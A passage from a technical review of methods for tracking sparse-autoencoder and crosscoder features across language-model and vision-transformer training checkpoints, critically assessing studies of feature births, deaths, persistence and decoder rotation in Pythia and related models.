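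Matching latents across checkpoints is easier than matching them across two separately trained models, because each checkpoint develops from the one before it. But training can change what a feature responds to, which makes activation matching less reliable. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a latent that fires on "firm" in every sense at the start of training but only on "firm" meaning a company by the end. A change like this lowers the correlation even if the later feature developed from the earlier one.

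### Births and deaths in Pythia

Stecher and colleagues applied activation matching to Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, two language models with published checkpoints from throughout training. They studied four layers of each model at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000 (the end of training). They trained a separate TopK dictionary for each checkpoint and layer, then matched latents one to one between successive checkpoints, using the correlation threshold of 0.5 described earlier.

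A latent counts as alive if it meets the minimum firing rate of 0.5%. A living latent with no match at the previous checkpoint counts as a birth, and one with no match at the next checkpoint counts as a death. A lineage is a chain of matches that starts at a birth.

The 0.5% rule restricts the study to latents that fire unusually often. Each dictionary for Pythia-160M has 49,152 latents with 32 active per token, so the average latent fires on only 0.065% of tokens. At the end of training, 2,408 latents were alive across the four layers, about 1.2% of the total. A latent also counts as dead if it drops from 101 firings to 99.

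The small sample is unlikely to produce matches by chance. If two unrelated latents each fire on 100 of 20,000 positions, they fire together on 0.5 positions on average, while a correlation of 0.5 requires about 50 shared positions. The greater risk is that all 100 of a latent's firings come from one or two documents.

Births per training step fell about 40-fold after the first 1,000 steps and roughly tenfold again over the rest of training. Dividing by steps exaggerates this decline, because the intervals between checkpoints grow from 1,000 to as many as 40,000 steps. If the model never changed and noise in the dictionaries left 500 latents unmatched in every comparison, births per step would still fall 40-fold, from 0.5 to 0.0125.

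Counting births per comparison avoids this problem. Stecher and colleagues also weight each birth by the number of tokens on which the new latent fires. In Pythia-160M, the weighted total is 1,288,000 for the first comparison, 154,000 for the second and about 23,000 on average for the last four. It fell roughly eightfold and then sevenfold, so births probably did slow down a great deal. The study has no checkpoint between the model with random weights and step 1,000, so the timing of births within those first 1,000 steps is unknown.

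A more serious concern is that the dictionaries were trained very briefly. The stated 4,000 batches of 64 come to 256,000 activation vectors, but an appendix gives 128,000. Even at the higher figure, the average latent in Pythia-160M fired about 170 times during training. Ghosh and colleagues used 5 million tokens, about 20 times as many, and their BatchTopK dictionaries still had few latents closely aligned with those of a reference dictionary. Some of the births and deaths in Pythia are therefore probably failures to learn the same latent twice.

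Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with other seeds and with a larger training budget. Across seeds, the number of long-lived latents varied by at most 12%, and their births remained concentrated at step 1,000. Similar totals don't show that the same latents survived, so a seed-mismatch baseline like the one for layers would be a more direct control.

### The latents that persist

A lineage counts as persistent if it is stable in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M has 51 persistent latents, including 37 that already existed at step 1,000. Pythia-410M has 49, including 29 that existed at that step. Stecher and colleagues call them a "carrier scaffold" and argue that later latents organise around it.

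They also tried stricter definitions of persistence. When a latent had to appear in at least four checkpoints to count as persistent, 73% of persistent latents were born by step 1,000. That share rose to 86% with a minimum of five checkpoints and 100% with six. They take this as support for an early scaffold, but the 100% figure is true by definition, because a latent present at all six checkpoints must exist at step 1,000.

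Broad latents were far more likely to survive. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the latents in the top quarter by firing entropy at step 1,000 lasted until the end of training, compared with 0.6% in the bottom quarter. Measurement could account for part of this gap, because frequent latents also recur more reliably between random seeds and narrow ones are closer to the 0.5% cut-off.

Firing patterns at step 1,000 also gave some indication of which latents would persist. When a logistic regression compared a latent that later persisted with one that didn't, it ranked the persistent one higher about 80% of the time in Pythia-160M and 83% in Pythia-410M. The regression was less useful for picking out individual latents. Of the 37 it rated most likely to persist in Pythia-160M, only four did, though this is nine times the rate expected from random picks.

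Stecher and colleagues carried out the group removals described earlier at all four layers together, and also tested a second control group: broad latents with many narrower ones nested under them, but without a persistent lineage. The table gives the increase in prediction loss in nats, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
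| Broad but not persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Nothing nested, similar firing rate | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Only the comparison with broad, non-persistent latents isolates the effect of persistence. At 160M, the two intervals overlap a lot. At 410M, the difference is clear, but latents with nothing nested under them did more damage than the broad ones, so a broad position in the hierarchy does not by itself make a latent important. The broad control group was matched by layer, nesting and number but not by firing rate, so firing rate could also explain the difference.

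Almost all the damage at 160M came from removing 19 of the 51 persistent latents. These 19 had low-confidence descriptions, and many fire on fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters or on the symbol that replaces unreadable text. Removing them raised the loss by 0.91 nats, with a very wide interval of 0.06 to 2.55. Removing the other 32, which have clearer meanings, raised it by 0.001. Stecher and colleagues argue that the result holds without the 19, but the remaining 32 are just as persistent by definition, and removing them together had no measurable effect.

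### The failed layer

None of the persistent latents in Pythia-160M come from layer 11, the last layer. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, the number of living latents there fell from 612 to 39. Over the same steps, the average length of the layer's activation vectors rose from 62 to 99, their largest entries shrank from 108 to 15, and the effective number of dimensions they occupied fell from 84 to 28. Yet the model's predictions kept improving. The drop in living latents therefore shows that these dictionaries stopped describing the layer well, and is poor evidence that the model lost hundreds of features.

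Training the dictionary ten times as much left 38 living latents at the end instead of 37, and Stecher and colleagues conclude that undertraining was not the cause. But the larger budget was only 1.28 million tokens. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 800 million tokens for every layer of Pythia-160M and report similar performance across layers. Some dictionary can probably describe layer 11, even if a briefly trained TopK one fails.

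The failure also affects the removal experiment, whose baseline model already runs on the dictionaries' reconstructions. At 160M, these probably include layer 11's. Reconstructing that layer harmed predictions more than replacing every vector with the layer's average, so the effects of removal at 160M were measured on a badly damaged model.

It also distorts the evidence for a growing scaffold. The share of living latents nested directly or indirectly under persistent ones rose from 31% at step 1,000 to 64% at the end. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000 it jumped from 45% to 62%, almost entirely because the number of living latents fell from 3,115 to 2,295. The number of nested latents rose only from 1,396 to 1,415. Pythia-410M had no such failure, and its share still rose from 23% to 53%.

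### Do firing patterns settle before directions?

Stecher and colleagues compared each persistent latent's firing pattern and decoder direction at every checkpoint with those at the end of training. At step 1,000, the correlation with the final firing pattern was already high, while the cosine similarity with the final decoder direction was close to chance and rose over the rest of training. They conclude that what a latent responds to settles before its decoder direction does.

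The selection method favours this result. Each link in a lineage requires an activation correlation of at least 0.5 but does not require a high decoder cosine similarity, so latents drop out if their firing changed sharply but not if only their decoder direction did. A fair comparison would also build lineages from decoder cosine similarity and check how stable the firing patterns are.

Training the dictionaries separately can also lower the cosines, as the seed studies showed. This noise should affect all checkpoints about equally, since every dictionary had the same training budget. It doesn't easily explain why the cosine rises, so the rise is reasonable evidence that the model's own directions change. It is harder to tell how much of the low value at step 1,000 comes from the model, and a seed baseline for the cosine would help here too.

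In another experiment, Stecher and colleagues gave the persistent latents in the final dictionaries their decoder directions from step 1,000. Loss rose by 0.96 nats at 160M and 0.61 at 410M, slightly more than when they removed the latents altogether. The geometry makes this plausible. If a latent has activation $f$ and its old direction is at right angles to the new one, the swap changes its contribution by a vector of length

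$$\| f d_{\text{old}} - f d_{\text{new}} \| = \sqrt{2}\, f,$$

while removal changes it by only $f$. The old directions are evidently of little use to the final model. That could be because the model changed or because the dictionary for step 1,000 never learned them well. Borrowing directions from a second dictionary for the final checkpoint would help to separate the two.

Other methods give more independent evidence of rotation. Ge and colleagues trained one crosscoder on 32 Pythia checkpoints and started its decoder weights at the same values for every checkpoint, so differences in seed can't explain differences in direction. For latents that emerged during training, the direction before about step 1,000 was nearly orthogonal to the direction just after it, and later rotation was more gradual. The later rotation is better evidence than the early change, because many of these latents barely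 existed before step 1,000, and a decoder vector close to zero has no reliable direction. Xu and colleagues also found that directions keep drifting after a latent's strongest examples have settled on one meaning.

A change in how the model produces its output may contribute. *Learning to Read Out* follows the matrix that converts the last layer's vectors into token scores, and finds that it reorganises between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through Pythia's training, a period that includes step 1,000 (0.7%). In one example, Pythia-1B at step 1,000 follows "The keys to the cabinet" with the wrong verb, "is", but the final model's matrix gives "are" from the same vector. The vector therefore contained the information before the model could use it correctly, and a feature may have to change direction as the output matrix develops.

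### Training time and depth in a vision transformer

Järve and colleagues followed latents across both training time and layers. They trained a small vision transformer with 12 layers to classify ImageNet photographs for 300 epochs, or passes through the training images. At each sampled epoch and layer, they trained a dictionary of 960 latents on the CLS token, which collects information about the whole image. Each latent therefore has one activation per image, and they compared latents by the Spearman correlation of their activations over 50,000 test images.

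The method scores a latent from a reference dictionary $A$ against another epoch and layer $B$ in two ways. The fixed-dictionary score applies dictionary $A$ to the activations at $B$ and checks whether the latent ranks the images as before. The independent-dictionary score searches a dictionary trained at $B$ for the latent with the highest correlation. The final score is the higher of the two:

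$$r_k = \max\Big(\rho_s\big(z_k^{A},\, z_k^{B \leftarrow A}\big),\; \max_j \rho_s\big(z_k^{A},\, z_j^{B}\big)\Big).$$

Here $z_k^{A}$ is the record of latent $k$ at $A$, $z_k^{B \leftarrow A}$ is its record when dictionary $A$ encodes the activations at $B$, and $z_j^{B}$ is the record of latent $j$ in the dictionary trained at $B$.

A feature whose direction rotates can have a low fixed-dictionary score even if the model still represents it. The independent dictionary may recover that feature, but it may also miss a feature that is present. Taking the higher of the two scores makes it less likely that a feature is wrongly counted as lost. It also gives unrelated latents more chances to score well, and the study has no shuffled baseline to measure how often this happens.

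A latent counts as present at a checkpoint if its score there is more than half its highest score at any checkpoint other than the reference. If that highest score is only 0.2, any score above 0.1 counts. This makes it possible to follow latents with very different score ranges, but weak matches can make a latent appear to persist across many checkpoints.

Järve and colleagues count a latent as migrating if the average layer where it is detectable shifts by more than one layer during training. Latents migrated mostly early in training and mostly towards earlier layers, by up to about 2.5 layers on average for some reference points. No more than 4% of latents from any reference point moved deeper. Latents in deep layers settled sooner, and those in early layers tended to last longer. Latents for a single class of image rose from 70 of 825 active latents at epoch 1 to 461 of 1,406 at epoch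 300. The kind of latent did not predict how it migrated.

Some apparent migration could come from the scoring. The fixed dictionary may give the higher score near the reference point and the independent dictionary may give the higher score further away, so the best layer can shift where the higher score changes from one to the other. The dictionaries were also trained with a limited budget and a single seed. Only about 32 of 960 latents are active per image, so most activations tie at zero, which Järve and colleagues acknowledge as a problem for Spearman correlation. Plotting the two scores separately would show which results depend on combining them.

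### Warm-started dictionaries and crosscoders

Other studies avoid matching by building the links into training. In SAE-Track, the method of Xu and colleagues, each checkpoint's dictionary starts from the trained weights of the previous one, and a latent keeps its number. Researchers can also train a crosscoder over checkpoints, with one decoder vector per checkpoint instead of one per layer. The designs lead to different expectations about what each method would record:

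| What happens in the model | Separate dictionaries with activation matching | Warm-started dictionaries | Crosscoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | False births and deaths where the dictionaries differ | No event | No event |
| A feature rotates but fires on the same tokens | One lineage | One latent, if the dictionary keeps up | One latent with a turning decoder vector |
| A feature gradually responds to different tokens | One lineage, if every link passes the threshold | One latent with a changing meaning | One latent, or several in succession |
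| One feature disappears and an unrelated one forms | A death and a birth | Possibly no event, if the new feature takes over the old number | One latent fades and another grows |

Warm starts rely on activations changing gradually. Xu and colleagues prove that one training step changes an activation vector by less than $\epsilon$ if the learning rate is below $\epsilon/(LG)$, where $G$ is an upper bound on the size of the gradient and $L$ is an upper bound on how strongly the activations respond to a change in the weights. But many of their later checkpoints are 5,000 steps apart, so the bound on the change between them is $5{,}000\,\epsilon$.

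Xu and colleagues trained the first dictionary for Pythia-410M on 300 million tokens and later ones on 5 or 15 million each. Among 256 sampled latents, some kept their meaning, some shifted to another, and some started as noise and came to represent a word or concept. Activation matching might record a shift as one latent disappearing and a new one appearing, whereas SAE-Track treats it as a change in a single latent. Xu and colleagues themselves consider strict tracking impractical.

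Running the procedure backwards from the final checkpoint gave similar overall results, which makes it less likely that early latents use up the dictionary's capacity and block later ones. But the backward run also reuses latent numbers, so it can't show that a number keeps referring to the same feature. Correlating the activations of same-numbered latents at successive checkpoints would test that directly.

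Ge and colleagues treat the length of a crosscoder latent's decoder vector at each checkpoint as a sign of how strongly the feature is present there. To check this, they trained linear probes to predict from each checkpoint's activations when a latent fires. Longer decoder vectors went with lower probe error (average correlation −0.87). Some latents existed from random initialisation and gradually faded, while others emerged from about step 1,000. Most of the emerging latents then lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. The checkpoints are unevenly spaced, with 20 of the 32 before step 10,000, so this percentage is not a share of training time.

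Crosscoders can also split one feature into several latents for different periods of training. Ge and colleagues found three latents in Pythia-160M that all fire on long passages of repeated text but exist during separate periods. Wider crosscoders had more such latents, although almost exactly one was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. Counting latents would therefore suggest that several features appeared and disappeared, when there seems to be one that changes gradually. Matching latents by activation across separate dictionaries might link these stages as one feature, because their firing patterns differ only slightly.

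The shared activation can also hide changes between checkpoints. Ge and colleagues argue that a crosscoder is unlikely to merge unrelated features, because their conflicting firing patterns would harm the reconstruction. But as with layers, one latent could cover two features if the second replaces the first during training and fires on the same tokens.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, compare only two or three checkpoints at a time, in versions of Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM with about a billion parameters. They measure when a latent matters for a task as well as when it is present. For two checkpoints, their relative indirect effect is

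$$\text{RelIE}_i = \frac{|\text{IE}_i^{(2)}|}{|\text{IE}_i^{(1)}| + |\text{IE}_i^{(2)}|},$$

where $\text{IE}_i^{(c)}$ estimates how much removing latent $i$ at checkpoint $c$ would change the model's preference for the correct verb form. A value of 0 means that the latent matters only at the first checkpoint, and 1 means that it matters only at the second.

Decoder length can be a poor guide to how much a latent matters at each checkpoint. For one agreement task in Pythia-1B, Bayazit and colleagues compared checkpoints after 128 million and 1 billion training tokens. They removed the ten most important latents one at a time and ranked them by how the damage was divided between the two checkpoints. This ranking had a rank correlation of 0.32 with relative decoder length and 0.93 with relative indirect effect. The advantage of indirect effect is partly expected, because it estimates the damage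 from removing a latent on the same task. In some OLMo comparisons, decoder length did slightly better.

Early in Pythia's training, many of the important latents responded to particular word fragments, such as "-ans". Later ones responded to grammatical groups, such as plural nouns for people. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can affect such findings. Their three-way comparison for Pythia uses checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, so it would not detect a latent that appeared and disappeared between the last two.

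A latent can also lose most of its effect without disappearing. One that fires on "man" had 52% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. The model may have represented the word throughout but relied on other latents for verb agreement in between.
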